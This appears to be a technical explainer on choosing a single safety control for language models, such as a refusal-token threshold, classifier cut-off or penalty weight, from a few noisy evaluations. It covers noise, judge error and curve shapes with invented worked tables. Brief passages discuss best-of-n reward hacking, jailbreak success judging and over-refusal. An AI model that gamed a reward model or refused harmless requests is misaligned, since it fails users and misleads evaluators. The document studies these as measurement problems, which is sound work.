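# Tuning a single safety-relevant parameter of a model with few noisy evaluations

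## The control, the response curve and what counts as the right setting

Many safety measures for AI language models depend on a single number that someone has to choose, such as the score at which a filter blocks a request or the weight given to avoiding harm in training. Moving the number one way makes the model help with more dangerous requests, and moving it the other way makes the model refuse more harmless ones. Developers cannot calculate the best value in advance, so they test the model at several values and compare the results. Each test takes money and computing time, and its result contains random error, so in practice developers choose a value based on a few noisy measurements. We call this number the control and each of its values a setting, written t.

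The refusal token is a simple example. A language model writes in tokens, short pieces of text that it produces one at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, on conversations in which every refusal opened with one special token and every ordinary answer with another. The model learned to produce the refusal token first and the refusal after it. When a request comes in, the software looks up the probability of the refusal token and writes that token if the probability exceeds a threshold T, which the developer can put anywhere between 0 and 1. A low T gives a model that refuses readily, a high T one that refuses rarely. (In the worked example further on, a larger t means more caution, so for this control t would be 1 − T.)

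Jain and colleagues tested the model on 1,379 requests. A model should refuse 1,000 of them, for example because they are dangerous or lack the information needed to answer. The other 379 only resemble such requests and deserve an answer. Lowering T to 0.1 raised the refusal rate in all five categories of requests that the model should refuse, but it also raised the refusal rate on the answerable requests from 13.3% to 22.8%.

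### Other controls of the same kind

A harm classifier is a separate program that scores how likely each request or reply is to be harmful, and the system blocks whatever scores above a cut-off. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe classifiers at Google DeepMind that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Cut-offs do not carry over well between models. *RISA* (2026) tests a range of refusal thresholds and concludes that one hand-picked value cannot replace calibration for each model.

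Steering changes a model's internal state, the long lists of numbers that hold its intermediate results as it processes text. Researchers can find a direction in these numbers that goes with refusing by taking the average for requests that call for refusal and subtracting the average for ordinary requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) added such a direction to the internal state, multiplied by a steering strength. It tested eleven directions built from different kinds of refusal, and all gave broadly the same trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals, so it is reasonable to treat refusal steering as a problem with a single parameter. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) instead removed a direction that goes with mistaken refusals, using a coefficient to set how much of the proper refusal behaviour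 to shield from the removal. Lowering the coefficient made the models comply with more harmless requests, but also with more harmful ones.

A safety penalty weight acts during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training pushes the model towards replies that score highly on a reward model, a second model trained to predict human ratings. The safety variant subtracts a harmfulness cost score, multiplied by a penalty weight λ, from the reward. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps λ fixed and applies it only to the part of the average cost above a threshold. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the user sets the threshold and the training procedure adjusts the weight during training. A weight that enforces a limit in this way is also called a Lagrange multiplier.

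Best-of-n sampling needs no extra training. The model writes n candidate replies, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The control is n. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a flawed reward model can make this selection worse. A construction in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) shows how. Suppose the model writes an unsafe reply with some small probability, say 1%, the safety filter wrongly lets it through, and the reward model wrongly scores it above the safe reply. The system then returns the unsafe reply whenever it is among the candidates. The probability of this is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 1% for one candidate and 63% for a hundred.

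Developers can also mix two models. Fine-tuning, or further training on a special task, often weakens a model's refusals even when the training data are harmless. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn, Su and colleagues, 2024) counters this by averaging the model's internal parameters from before and after fine-tuning. The merged parameters are (1 − m) times the old ones plus m times the new ones, where the mixing weight m is between 0 and 1. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead blends a safe model with an optimised one, and its control is a cap on how many times more probable the blended model can make any reply than the safe model does.

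### The response curve

An evaluation measures the model at one setting t on a fixed number of prompts. The harmful prompts are used to estimate the harmful compliance rate h(t), the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils. The harmless prompts are used to estimate the over-refusal rate r(t), the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. A response curve is the true average score as a function of the setting, which a developer would see only with unlimited prompts and repetitions. Scores from real evaluations scatter around the curve, if only because a different sample of prompts would have given a different count.

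The table below is an invented example, small enough to work through by hand. The control, t, has eleven settings, and a larger t makes the model more cautious. The developer, who cannot see the table, will accept a harmful compliance rate of at most 5%.

| Setting t | Harmful compliance h (%) | Over-refusal r (%) | Combined score S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 27 | 1.5 | 17.5 |
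| 0.2 | 22 | 2 | 32 |
| 0.3 | 16 | 3 | 49 |
| 0.4 | 11 | 5 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 8 | 71 |
| 0.6 | 4.5 | 13 | 73.5 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 20 | 71 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 30 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 42 | 53.5 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 55 | 42 |

The combined score is S = 100 − 3h − r, so one percentage point of harmful compliance counts as much as three points of over-refusal. In this example, both curves are monotone, as h only falls and r only rises when t increases. S is single-peaked, meaning it rises up to one setting and falls after it. Real controls can produce curves that aren't monotone. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the refusal rate for unsafe requests climbed with steering strength up to about 0.3 to 0.5 and then collapsed to near zero.

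### Three tasks

In the crossing task, the developer looks for the setting at which a response curve meets a limit, written α. In the table, h is 7% at t = 0.5 and 4.5% at t = 0.6, so the curve crosses a limit of 5% somewhere between them, and 0.6 is the lowest listed setting that meets the limit. The limit can also apply to the other curve. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set the cut-offs of Anthropic's weapons classifiers so that they would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. A crossing may not exist. In an experiment by Jain and colleagues on questions about dates and recent events, the rate of mistaken refusals stayed above roughly 35% at every threshold, so a developer with a limit of 20% would have found no setting that met it.

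In the peak task the developer combines everything into one score and looks for the setting that maximises it. In the table that is again t = 0.6, with S = 73.5. Kramár and colleagues chose their classifier's threshold this way, by minimising a weighted average of its error rates. Missed attacks had weight 5. False alarms had weight 50 on everyday requests but only 2 on harmless questions about computer security, where they thought an occasional mistake acceptable. They had also tried hard cut-offs on the false-alarm rate, but dropped these because they found the sudden jumps in the resulting score confusing. Choosing n in best-of-n sampling is usually a peak task as well. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier findings that performance first rises and then falls as n increases, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point the hacking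 threshold.

Developers most often want the most helpful setting that respects a limit. Prinster and colleagues write this as maximising the expected reward while keeping the expected loss at or below α. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the objective of Safe RLHF, an established training method, in the same form, with a helpfulness score to maximise and a ceiling on the average harmfulness score.

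If h falls and r rises with t, the constrained task has the same answer as finding where h crosses α. Let t* be the lowest setting with h(t*) ≤ α. Because h falls, the settings that meet the limit are t* and all those above it. Because r rises, t* has the lowest over-refusal rate of these, so it is the most helpful setting that meets the limit. The developer can find t* without measuring r, and needs the harmless prompts only to measure how much the limit increases over-refusal.

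Joad and colleagues used a rule of this form to choose a steering strength. From a short list, they took the smallest strength that made the model refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts while keeping mistaken refusals below "a chosen threshold". That threshold may not have been strict. They report results for one model, Gemma-2-9B, at a strength of 100, where it refused between 88% and 100% of benign prompts, depending on the steering direction.

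The argument fails if either curve changes direction. When strong steering makes refusal collapse, a setting above t* may violate the limit again, so a developer cannot assume that every setting above a safe one is also safe. The best permitted setting can also be well above the crossing if helpfulness means answer quality, which need not fall steadily as the control increases.

The crossing and the peak coincide in the example, but the consequences of narrowly missing them depend on the developer's goal. If a developer with a firm limit stops at 0.5, the model exceeds the limit, at 7%. At 0.7 the model stays within the limit but refuses seven more harmless requests in every hundred. For a developer who cares only about S, both settings fall 2.5 points short of the best.

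### Choices that no search settles

The answer of 0.6 depends on the 5% limit and on the weight of 3 on h in the score, and neither figure comes from measuring the model. The crossing task gives 0.5 with a limit of 10% and 0.8 with a limit of 2%, and at 0.8 the model refuses 30% of harmless requests. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 removes 2.5 points of harmful compliance and adds 5 points of over-refusal, so it raises the score only if the weight on h is more than 2. Going from 0.6 to 0.7 removes 1.5 points and adds 7, which raises the score only if the weight is above about 4.7. The score therefore peaks at 0.6 for any weight between 2 and about 4.7, at 0.5 for a weight of 1, and at 0.7 for a weight of 5.

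Percentages can also hide how many people a setting affects. If one request in a thousand is harmful, then over 100,000 requests, raising the setting from 0.5 to 0.6 prevents two or three harmful replies and causes about 5,000 mistaken refusals, or some 2,000 for each harmful reply prevented. That is far too many refusals if the harmful replies are rude jokes, but many people would accept them to prevent working instructions for a weapon.

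Kramár and colleagues report making such a judgement. They first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, found that their classifiers missed far too many, and raised the weight to 5. With the weight at 1, the classifier they chose for further study missed 16.7% of short attack requests and raised false alarms on 0.21% of everyday ones. With the weight at 5, it missed 8.6% and raised false alarms on 0.7%. The threshold may not account for the whole difference, since the weights also affected which of 100 trained copies they kept. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they asked whether a request was harmful, has no threshold to adjust and made the same errors under both weightings, but it rose from eighth to first in their ranking when the weight increased.

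Using a standard score still requires judgement about what goes into it. Jain and colleagues used F1, which combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of requests needing refusal that the model refused. Moving from the model's default behaviour to a threshold of 0.1 changed F1 only from 0.940 to 0.938, but raised the rate of mistaken refusals by nearly ten percentage points. One reason is that the test had 1,000 requests to refuse and only 379 to answer, so a percentage point of missed refusals is ten requests, while a percentage point of mistaken refusals is fewer than four. A test with more requests to answer would have penalised the low threshold more heavily.

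The choice between a limit and a combined score is also a value judgement. Suppose that over-refusal in the example jumped to 40% at t = 0.6 and stayed at least that high beyond it. The answer to the crossing task would still be 0.6, because the limit on harm applies however much helpfulness is lost, but the peak of S would move to 0.5, where the model exceeds the limit. Prinster and colleagues point out that people usually know what level of risk they will tolerate, while most training methods require a penalty weight or a cap on how far the model may change. Users then have to find by trial and error which weight or cap produces the risk they had in mind, and these trials use up scarce evaluations.

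People can disagree even about which requests are harmful. Wang and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B how to cut off the heads of some fish for cooking. With their coefficient at 1 the model refused, at 0.8 it replied but advised against the idea, and at 0.6 it gave step-by-step instructions. Most cooks would find the refusal unreasonable. Wang and colleagues say that there is no clear line between safe and unsafe requests and no standard for how compliant an answer should be, and conclude that the coefficient should suit the use.

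### What a new setting costs

The number of settings a developer can try depends mainly on how much work must be repeated each time the setting changes. A threshold on a score requires almost no repeated work. Once the developer has stored the scores from a refusal token or a harm classifier, testing another threshold only requires a recount, so one set of responses can serve for many settings. Jain and colleagues ran a sweep of this kind. They ran the model on each request just far enough to see which special token it would write and took that token as the verdict, without generating the reply or having a second model judge it. This shortcut is slightly less accurate. In a check without a threshold, the token disagreed with the judge's verdict on the full reply in 75 of 1,371 cases (5.5%).

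Steering strength and the mixing weight between two models take more work to test. Changing either one changes what the model writes, so old replies are of little use for judging the new setting, and the developer has to generate new ones and have them judged. The mixed parameters themselves are quick to compute and, as Farn and colleagues stress, need no further training.

Controls that act during training take the most compute to tune, because each new setting requires another training run. This is true of a penalty weight and of the share of refusals in the training data, which was the usual way to adjust refusal rates before the refusal token. Jain and colleagues call a sweep over that share expensive, and even intractable once several categories of refusal interact. Two runs at the same setting can also turn out differently, so with only one run per setting, the developer can't tell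 whether a difference between settings came from the control or from chance.

The developer in the invented example can run eight evaluations, each on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, for a total of 3,200 replies. Eight evaluations are too few to test all eleven settings. On average, 200 harmful prompts produce nine harmful replies at t = 0.6, the right setting, and fourteen at t = 0.5, which breaks the limit, a difference of only five replies.

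## How noisy a safety score is

The counts of nine and fourteen harmful replies in the example are averages, and in a single evaluation either can easily be three or four higher or lower. Part of this error comes from which prompts are in the test, and part from the model, which may refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time. The judge, usually another language model that labels each reply as harmful or harmless, also makes mistakes. For controls that act during training, two runs at the same setting produce somewhat different models. Testing more prompts reduces the error from the choice of prompts and from the model's randomness, but not the error from a judge biased toward one label or from differences between training runs.

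### The standard error of one evaluation

Suppose the true harmful compliance rate at some setting is p, and the developer collects one reply to each of n unrelated prompts. A reply scores 1 if it is harmful and 0 otherwise, so a single score has variance p(1 − p). The measured rate is the average of the n scores. Its variance is p(1 − p)/n, so its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Since p is unknown, developers substitute the measured rate for it in this formula. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting a standard error with every evaluation score.

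At t = 0.6, where p is 4.5%, the standard error with 200 prompts is √(0.045 × 0.955 / 200) = 0.0147, or 1.5 percentage points. At t = 0.5 it is 1.8 points. Halving either error takes four times as many prompts.

The developer accepts a setting if at most 10 of the 200 replies are harmful. The number of harmful replies follows a binomial distribution, so the probability of exactly k is C(200, k) pᵏ(1 − p)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(200, k) is the number of ways to pick k prompts out of 200. With p = 0.07, the probabilities for k = 0 to 10 add up to 16.6%, so t = 0.5, which breaks the limit, appears to meet it about one time in six. With p = 0.045, the probability of 11 or more harmful replies is 29.1%, so t = 0.6 appears to break the limit about three times in ten.

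The combined score S is even noisier, because it multiplies the error in h by three. At t = 0.6 its standard error is 5.0 points, but the true score there is only 2.5 points higher than at 0.5 or 0.7. One evaluation at each of these settings therefore gives very little evidence about which is best.

The formula breaks down when harmful replies are very rare. If none of 200 replies is harmful, it gives a standard error of zero, yet a model with a true rate of 1% produces no harmful replies to 200 prompts 13% of the time. Exact confidence bounds, covered in a later section, avoid this problem. The formula also assumes that the prompts are unrelated, but safety tests often contain several rewordings of the same request. Ignoring such grouping can make the standard error much too small. For a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller reports a standard error of 0.44 points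 when the grouping is ignored and 1.34 points when it is taken into account.

### Randomness in the model's answers

A language model picks each token partly at random. The temperature sets how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token. The seed is a number that starts the random number generator, so a different seed normally gives a different reply.

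In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often changing the temperature or seed turns a refusal into something else. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. That gave 20 replies per request and model, or 70,080 in all. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 replies. When only the seed changed, the share was 5–12% at temperature 0 and 13–24% at temperature 1. The changes at temperature 0 probably come from tiny hardware rounding differences and some inconsistency in the judge.

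Some of these changes were only between refusal and partial help. Counting partial help as refusal lowered the average share of requests with mixed labels from 24.9% to 11.4%, and counting it as compliance lowered it to 17.8%. Instability also varied by topic. A request was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies shared a label. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, while none of the 15 about self-harm were.

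For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also measured how often the label from a single reply was wrong, treating the majority label over all 20 replies to a request as correct. A single reply gave the wrong label for 7.5% of requests, and the majority label of ten replies was wrong for 2.2%. With the temperature fixed and the majority label of five replies treated as correct, a single reply gave the wrong label for 1.3% of requests at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1. These error rates are probably a little too low, because the replies being tested were also counted in the majority vote.

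A developer who is tuning a control needs the average over all requests, and in the average many of these errors cancel, because some requests look safer than they are and others look less safe. The standard error above already includes this randomness when each prompt gets one reply. Miller splits the variance into two parts:

variance of the score = (variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt) / n

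The variance between prompts measures how much the probability of a harmful reply differs from prompt to prompt. The variance within a prompt measures how much the replies differ when the same prompt is repeated. Collecting K replies per prompt divides only the within-prompt variance by K.

For example, the model at t = 0.6 might always refuse 90% of the harmful prompts and fulfil each of the rest 45% of the time, for an overall rate of 4.5%. Sampling five replies to each of the 200 prompts would reduce the standard error from 1.5 to 1.1 points. Sampling one reply to each of 1,000 different prompts would reduce it to 0.7 with the same number of replies. Repeating prompts therefore makes sense mainly when the developer has run out of new ones. Counting the repeated replies as 1,000 independent results would understate the standard error as 0.7 points instead of 1.1.

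The score hardly changes between repetitions when the test is run at temperature 0, but Miller advises against this unless users will also get the model at temperature 0. In the example just given, if refusal is the model's most probable response to every prompt, the test at temperature 0 would show no harmful replies, while users of the model at a higher temperature would get them 4.5% of the time.

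### Comparing settings on the same prompts

If the developer tests t = 0.5 and t = 0.6 on separate sets of 200 prompts, the variances of the two scores add. The standard error of the difference is then 2.3 points, nearly as large as the true difference of 2.5, so t = 0.5 looks safer than t = 0.6 about one time in eight.

Testing both settings on the same prompts removes part of this error. A prompt that is hard to refuse tends to raise both scores, so its effect largely cancels in the difference. In Miller's formula, the variance of the difference is

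(Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)) / n

where A and B are the scores of one prompt at the two settings. The covariance is positive if the two settings tend to fail on the same prompts.

With yes-or-no scores, only the prompts on which the settings differ affect the comparison. Let b be the share of prompts that the model fulfils only at 0.5, and c the share that it fulfils only at 0.6. The difference is b − c, and its variance is (b + c − (b − c)²)/n. If b is 3.5% and c is 1%, the standard error is 1.5 points instead of 2.3, and each of two separate sets would need 2.4 times as many prompts to reach the same standard error. Under Miller's formula for sample size, the developer would need about 560 shared prompts, or 1,360 in each of two separate sets, to detect this difference 80% of the time with a 5% risk of reporting a difference where there is none.

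Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, used paired comparisons to evaluate a penalty weight. They optimised the safety instruction that a model reads before each user request, and the weight set how strongly the objective penalised the instruction's effect on harmless requests. They tried 16 weights between 0 and 5,000. In the final test, they collected five replies to each of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and had a judge label every reply five times. They took the majority label and subtracted the results for the original instruction with the same seeds. Their strongest candidate reduced successful attacks by 3.9 points (95% interval 1.0 to 6.7) and over-refusal by 4.0 points (95% interval 1.1 to 7.0). The intervals come from five repetitions on the same prompts, so they don't include variation from the choice of prompts or from repeating the optimisation.

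Pairing doesn't help the developer compare a score with a fixed limit. If the 200 prompts are unusually easy to refuse, the scores are too low at every setting, and the curve seems to cross 5% too early. With fresh prompts for each evaluation, the settings don't all share the same error, and a curve drawn through all eight scores rests on 1,600 different harmful prompts instead of 200. Shared prompts are therefore better for the peak task, while fresh prompts are better for the crossing task if the developer has enough of them.

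### Mistakes by the judge

A judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless replies that it lets through. The rate it reports, on average, is

observed rate = h × sensitivity + (1 − h)(1 − specificity)

If 50 of 1,000 replies are harmful, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 will flag about 45 of them, along with about 19 of the 950 harmless replies. The measured rate is then 6.4%, when the true rate is 5%. The judge is far more accurate on harmless replies, but there are so many of them that false alarms outnumber missed harms by almost four to one.

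This error is a bias, so using more prompts doesn't reduce it. At t = 0.6 the true rate of 4.5% is measured as 6.0% on average, and at t = 0.7 the true rate of 3% is measured as 4.6%. With unlimited prompts the developer would confidently choose 0.7 and refuse 20% of harmless requests instead of 13%. If the limit were 2%, no setting would pass, because false alarms alone add almost 2%. A judge that misses harm shifts the crossing the other way. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and no false alarms, the true rate of 7% at t = 0.5 would be measured as 4.2%, and the developer would accept a setting that breaks the limit.

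If the developer knows both error rates, they can correct the score with h = (observed rate − 0.02)/0.88. Comparing the uncorrected score with 6.4% instead of 5% has the same effect. The correction raises the standard error at t = 0.6 from 1.5 to 1.9 points, and the developer also has to measure the error rates. If people check 200 harmless replies by hand, the judge's false-alarm rate of 2% is still uncertain by about one point, and an error of that size shifts the corrected score by about one point at every setting.

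A judge's published accuracy may not apply to the replies in question. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies to jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the four judges they tested were only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Averaging several judges didn't solve the problem, because they often agreed on the wrong answer. However, the sample contained only replies that another judge had flagged as harmful, so it left out the plain refusals that make up most of an ordinary safety test and are easy to label. The result shows that judges do badly on difficult replies to jailbreaks, but it doesn't give their overall sensitivity or specificity.

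Schwinn and colleagues correct the measured rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that really are harmful. This removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harm the judge missed. When tuning a control, a precision measured at one setting would also give wrong corrections at the others, because precision changes with the setting even when the judge doesn't. In the example, the judge's precision is 90% at t = 0.3 but only 58% at t = 0.7, where there are fewer harmful replies.

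Sensitivity and specificity can also change with the setting. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest steering strength that raised a model's refusal rate by ten points. Their judge counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot". In a check of 160 replies against an independent judge, it raised one false alarm but found only 57.5% of the refusals, because many of them used other words. At these error rates, the true refusal rate would have to rise by about 18 points before the measured rate rose by ten, so the strengths they report are probably too high, as they acknowledge. Agreement with the independent judge fell to 50% at the highest strength, where the model often produced repetitive nonsense, so one correction for all settings would not have been enough.

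A judge can also give different verdicts on the same reply. When Larsen's judge labelled five identical replies to a request, the labels were mixed for 1 of 643 requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 9 of 154 to Qwen 2.5 7B. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied this effect for four kinds of jailbreak, five models and two judges. With the judge at temperature 0, the success rate was the same whether a jailbreak needed one harmful verdict or ten in a row to count as a success. At temperature 1, the success rate under the ten-verdict rule was 15 to 54 percentage points lower than at temperature 0, and the largest drop was from 86% to 32%.

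Monteuuis and colleagues go too far in concluding that a single verdict exaggerates how often jailbreaks succeed, because they compare it with ten harmful verdicts in a row, a much stricter standard. A reply that the judge labels harmful 90% of the time would meet that standard only 35% of the time. Their test also had just ten prompts, so one changed result moved the rate by ten percentage points. Running the judge at temperature 0 is an easy way to remove most of the noise in its verdicts, but it doesn't reduce bias.

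*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compared several judges and test sets and found that they led to different conclusions about how fine-tuning affects safety. A developer should therefore use the same judge and the same source of prompts throughout a search.

### Differences between training runs

Training involves random choices too, such as the order of the examples. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on two harmless datasets, five times each, changing only the random seed. They tested every version on the same 440 unsafe requests. At the extreme, one version of Llama 3.2 1B fulfilled 73% of the requests and another 82%. Randomness in the answers gives each score a standard error of at most 2 points, and five scores that differed only because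 of that error would typically span less than 5 points. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from training, although it is the widest of at least twenty such gaps.

The Llama versions were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher who used only one seed might have found the opposite.

Other training methods may vary less. *HARC* (2026) repeated a form of safety training with three seeds and found little variation in over-refusal on both model families it tested, or in Llama's resistance to four kinds of attack. But three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. If results are normally distributed across seeds, the true standard deviation could be from half to six times the observed one.

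More prompts can't average out a run's deviation, because the same trained model answers all of them. If the run came out two points more harmful than is typical for its setting, then every prompt in the test measures a model that is two points too harmful. Writing τ for the typical size of such deviations, the variance of a score as an estimate of the response curve is

τ² + p(1 − p)/n

and only the second term shrinks as n grows. With τ at 2 points, an invented figure, the standard error at t = 0.6 is 2.5 points with 200 prompts and still 2.1 with 2,000. Training twice and testing each model on 100 prompts gives 2.0.

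This deviation matters only if the developer wants to learn about the setting. A developer who will release the tested model itself needs that model's rate, which more prompts measure better. But anyone who uses the score to choose the next setting, or who retrains at the chosen one, has to account for τ. Fixing the seed doesn't solve this. According to earlier work cited in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), training runs can diverge even with every seed fixed, because of small irregularities in the computation. Even if a run were perfectly repeatable, repeating it would produce the same deviation each time.

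### More settings or more prompts

If the cost depends only on the number of replies, the developer could split the 1,600 replies to harmful prompts differently than into eight evaluations of 200. The table shows the effect of each split at the two settings nearest the limit, assuming a perfect judge and no differences between training runs.

| Evaluations | Harmful prompts in each | Standard error at t = 0.6 (points) | Chance that 0.5 seems to pass | Chance that 0.6 seems to fail |
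|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100 | 2.1 | 29% | 30% |
| 8 | 200 | 1.5 | 17% | 29% |
| 4 | 400 | 1.0 | 7% | 27% |
| 2 | 800 | 0.7 | 1% | 22% |

Adding prompts soon shows that t = 0.5 is over the limit, but it does little to confirm that t = 0.6 is under it, because the true rate at 0.6 is only half a point below the limit. To put two standard errors between the true rate and the limit, the developer needs about 650 prompts at 0.5 and nearly 6,900 at 0.6. The developer can't run 6,900 prompts here, so it is more realistic to accept that 0.6 may fail the evaluation and that the search may end at 0.7.

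Splitting the prompts evenly across settings is rarely best. At t = 0.2 the true rate is 22%, which is four standard errors above the limit with only 100 prompts. The developer can therefore test distant settings with few prompts and save most of them for settings near the point where the rate crosses the limit. The developer can also leave harmless prompts until later, because they aren't needed to find that point. Using the whole budget of 3,200 replies on harmful prompts would allow eight evaluations of 400 replies each.

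How many settings to test also depends on whether the score at one setting helps predict the scores at others. If the developer judges each setting only by its own score, dividing the same prompts among more settings makes every verdict unreliable and raises the chance that some bad setting passes by luck (a later section deals with this). If the developer can assume a smooth curve and fit it to all the scores, each score also helps estimate the curve at neighbouring settings, and sixteen evaluations of 100 prompts can locate the crossing about as well as eight of 200.

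For a control that acts during training, the best split also depends on the price of a run. If a run costs as much as R replies, about √(R × p(1 − p)/τ²) prompts per run gives the smallest error for a given budget. With τ again at 2 points and p at 4.5%, that is about 200 prompts if a run costs as much as 400 replies, and about 1,000 if it costs as much as 10,000. Beyond that number, the money is better spent on another training run at the same setting or a nearby one.

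## What shapes the response curve takes

A developer can't determine eleven true values from eight noisy scores without assuming something about the shape of the response curve. If harmful compliance only falls as t increases, a clear failure at t = 0.4 rules out every lower setting without another test. If that assumption is wrong, the developer rejects settings that might have been fine and trusts other untested ones.

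### Four shapes

*The Influence of Shape Constraints on the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (Cheshire, Menard and Carpentier, 2021) defines three shapes for a list of K settings with true averages μ₁, …, μ_K. The list is monotone if μ₁ ≤ … ≤ μ_K. (For a curve that only falls, the settings are taken in reverse order.) It is single-peaked if the values never fall up to some setting and never rise after it. It is concave if every value between the ends is at least the average of its two neighbours. With evenly spaced settings, this means each step up is no larger than the one before, and once the curve turns down, each step down is at least as large as the one before.

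Smoothness limits how steeply the curve can rise or fall. In one common version, the scores of two settings a distance d apart differ by at most L × d, for some fixed number L. Any finite table of scores satisfies this if L is large enough, so the assumption helps only when the developer has reason to believe L is small.

The invented scores below show one curve of each kind.

| Setting | Monotone | Single-peaked | Concave | Merely smooth |
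|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 12 | 40 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 15 | 60 | 42 |
| 0.6 | 52 | 80 | 70 | 35 |
| 0.8 | 53 | 40 | 65 | 45 |
| 1.0 | 90 | 38 | 45 | 52 |

The monotone curve can stay flat for a while and then jump by 38 points. The single-peaked curve rises only from 10 to 15 before jumping to 80, so a developer who had tested only the first three settings would see no sign of the peak. A concave curve can't do this, because any rises before the 65-point one would have to be at least as large. The smooth curve never changes by more than 10 points per step, but it has one peak at 0.2 and a higher one at 1.0.

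Every concave curve is single-peaked, if a monotone curve counts as having its peak at one end, but a single-peaked curve need not be concave. In the shared example, the combined score S is single-peaked but not concave, because its first three steps grow from 8.5 to 14.5 to 17 points. From t = 0.2 upwards the steps only shrink, so S is concave on that part of the range, which contains the peak.

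### When a curve has to be monotone

A cut-off on a fixed score always gives a monotone true curve. Lowering a harm classifier's cut-off from 0.8 to 0.6 keeps every blocked request blocked and adds the requests that scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the share of blocked requests can't fall, however bad the classifier is. If the developer applies every cut-off to the same stored scores, the measured curve is monotone too. If the developer uses fresh prompts for each cut-off, the measured curve may not be monotone.

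This guarantee covers only blocking. Lowering the threshold on a refusal token never makes the model write that token less often, but it reduces harmful compliance only if a real refusal follows the token.

The guarantee also doesn't cover a combined score, which can have several peaks even when both of its parts are monotone. Suppose four increasingly strict cut-offs give harmful compliance rates (h) of 30%, 10%, 10% and 2% and over-refusal rates (r) of 1%, 2%, 30% and 31%. Then S = 100 − 3h − r, with h and r in percentage points, is 9, 68, 40 and 63. This can happen when many harmless requests score between two groups of harmful ones. A developer who chooses a cut-off by a weighted error, as Kramár and colleagues did, should therefore compute the error at every cut-off from the stored scores.

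### Penalty weights

For a penalty weight, monotonicity holds in theory if training works perfectly. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, study a training objective that rewards helpfulness, subtracts a penalty C for each unsafe reply and discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. A constant β sets how strong that last restraint is. The ideal model under this objective gives each reply a probability proportional to

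starting probability × exp((helpfulness − C × s)/β)

where s is 1 for an unsafe reply and 0 for a safe one. For a given request, add up starting probability × exp(helpfulness/β) over all safe replies and call the total A. Call the same total over all unsafe replies B. The probability of an unsafe reply is then

B e^(−C/β) / (A + B e^(−C/β))

and this falls whenever C rises. With A = B and β = 1, it is 50% at C = 0, 27% at C = 1 and 5% at C = 3. If measured harmfulness rises with the penalty, the cause must be imperfect training, a mismatch between the safety labels in training and in testing, or noise.

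Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. They trained it with eight values of the weight C (5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 45 and 50) and had it write one reply to each of about 3,000 test prompts. Separate models scored the replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. Small weights barely improved harmlessness. C = 30 gave the best balance between the two, and from 40 upwards the model lost helpfulness without becoming more harmless.

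Nguyen and colleagues explain this as the penalty overwhelming the helpfulness signal. They also warn that large weights make training numerically unstable, because the loss contains a factor that grows like e^C, which is about 5 × 10²¹ at C = 50. To keep C moderate, they edited the training data, which are pairs of replies with one marked as preferred. They swapped the labels when the preferred reply was unsafe and the other safe, and dropped pairs in which both were unsafe. The formula for the ideal model therefore describes the trained models only loosely.

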